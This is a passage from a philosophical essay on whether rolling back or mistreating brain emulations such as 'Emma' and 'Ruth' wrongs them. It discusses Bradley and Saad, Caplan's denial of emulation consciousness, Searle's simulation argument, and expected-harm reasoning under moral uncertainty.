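Bradley and Saad reject the defence, which Emma's developers might offer, that her life is good for her on balance and that the alternative was never to create her. They first reply that buyers probably wouldn't pay for kind treatment, just as most people buy cheaper meat from animals that had worse lives. They also deny that benefits cancel wrongs, quoting Schwitzgebel's point that he could not justify punching a colleague by citing his past support for her pay rise. And a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another, so a later Emma's happiness cannot make up for wrongs to earlier ones.

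That last answer depends on treating the copies as separate people. On Parfit's view, a good life for the restored Ruth would matter somewhat to the Ruth who refused, at least when the rollback is short. But the defence fails for a simpler reason, which is that Ruth already exists, so never having created her is no longer an option. The alternatives to rolling her back are to leave her running, move her to other work or retire her.

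The developers might also argue that mistreating Emma prevents something worse, such as less scrupulous rivals getting there first or unsafe emulations taking power from humanity. Bradley and Saad are suspicious because so many historical atrocities were justified this way. The argument about rivals also tends to be self-fulfilling, since each company that acts on it gives the others a reason to do the same. Bradley and Saad do not rule out that an emergency could justify such treatment. Rollback is far easier to justify for a researcher who volunteers for hourly resets while working to prevent a catastrophe than for an insurer that wants to keep rejecting claims.

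### If emulations feel nothing

Caplan thinks that emulations would not really be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. If he is right, restoring Ruth would not wrong her, and a world of enslaved emulations would be a great outcome, because humans would be rich and safe and nobody would suffer.

Caplan states this view without defending it in his exchange with Hanson, but others have defended something like it. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Perhaps consciousness, like wetness, depends on what a thing is made of, so that a program could reproduce every pattern in a brain without producing any experience. Some scientific theories, such as integrated information theory, also arguably imply that consciousness requires a kind of hardware that ordinary computers lack. Bradley and Saad concede that science could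 hardly rule out a biological view conclusively.

Caplan's readers objected in the comments. Dan Hill asked which part of a human mind an emulation would have to lack to avoid being conscious. A follower of Searle can answer that it need not lack any, because consciousness depends on the physical material. Jan Mikkelsen argued that if threats of pain improve an emulation's work, as Caplan expects, it is reasonable to think the emulation is conscious. But an emulation reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour, so it would flinch at threats and protest against rollback whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, its calm acceptance would be no evidence that it felt nothing.

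The better objection to Searle's comparison is that simulating some things, unlike simulating rain, produces the real thing. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. The storm example does not settle the dispute over whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition.

Caplan's view is in the minority among specialists, but it is not fringe. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, 22 per cent of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting consciousness in future AI systems, while 50 per cent accepted or leaned towards accepting it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67 per cent thought that machines could be conscious and 12 per cent thought they could not. Neither question was about emulations, which copy a conscious brain much more closely than other AI systems do, so fewer specialists may doubt that emulations could be conscious.

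His conclusion also needs a second premise, that nobody can wrong a being that isn't conscious. Some philosophers reject this premise and hold that having desires, or acting on reasons, is enough to give a being interests. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that we can attribute preferences to a digital mind without deciding whether it is conscious, because preferences help to explain what it does. This matters more for rollback than for torture. If Ruth feels nothing, nobody can hurt her, but she is still trying to carry out a plan, and the operator still overrides it. It is unclear whether frustrating the plans of an unfeeling agent wrongs it, and many people would say it does not.

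Someone unsure whether an emulated worker can be wronged has to decide how likely it must be to matter. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that its interests are comparable to a human's. They point out that we would not accept anything like a 1 per cent risk of serious harm from an airline or a drinks company. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat emulated animals, whose moral status he considers uncertain. Reasoning by analogy about Ruth leads back to the case of the employer with the pill.

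Expected deaths can be high even on a sceptic's estimates. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance that emulations have interests like ours, and a 10 per cent chance that, if they do, each rollback is a death. The 4,100 rollbacks at one assessor's desk in a clock year would then cause about four expected deaths. A sceptic may distrust sums that multiply small guesses by large numbers, with some justification, since the same method can make almost any precaution look compulsory. Caplan could add that caution also does harm if it denies humans cheap labour for the sake of machines that feel nothing.
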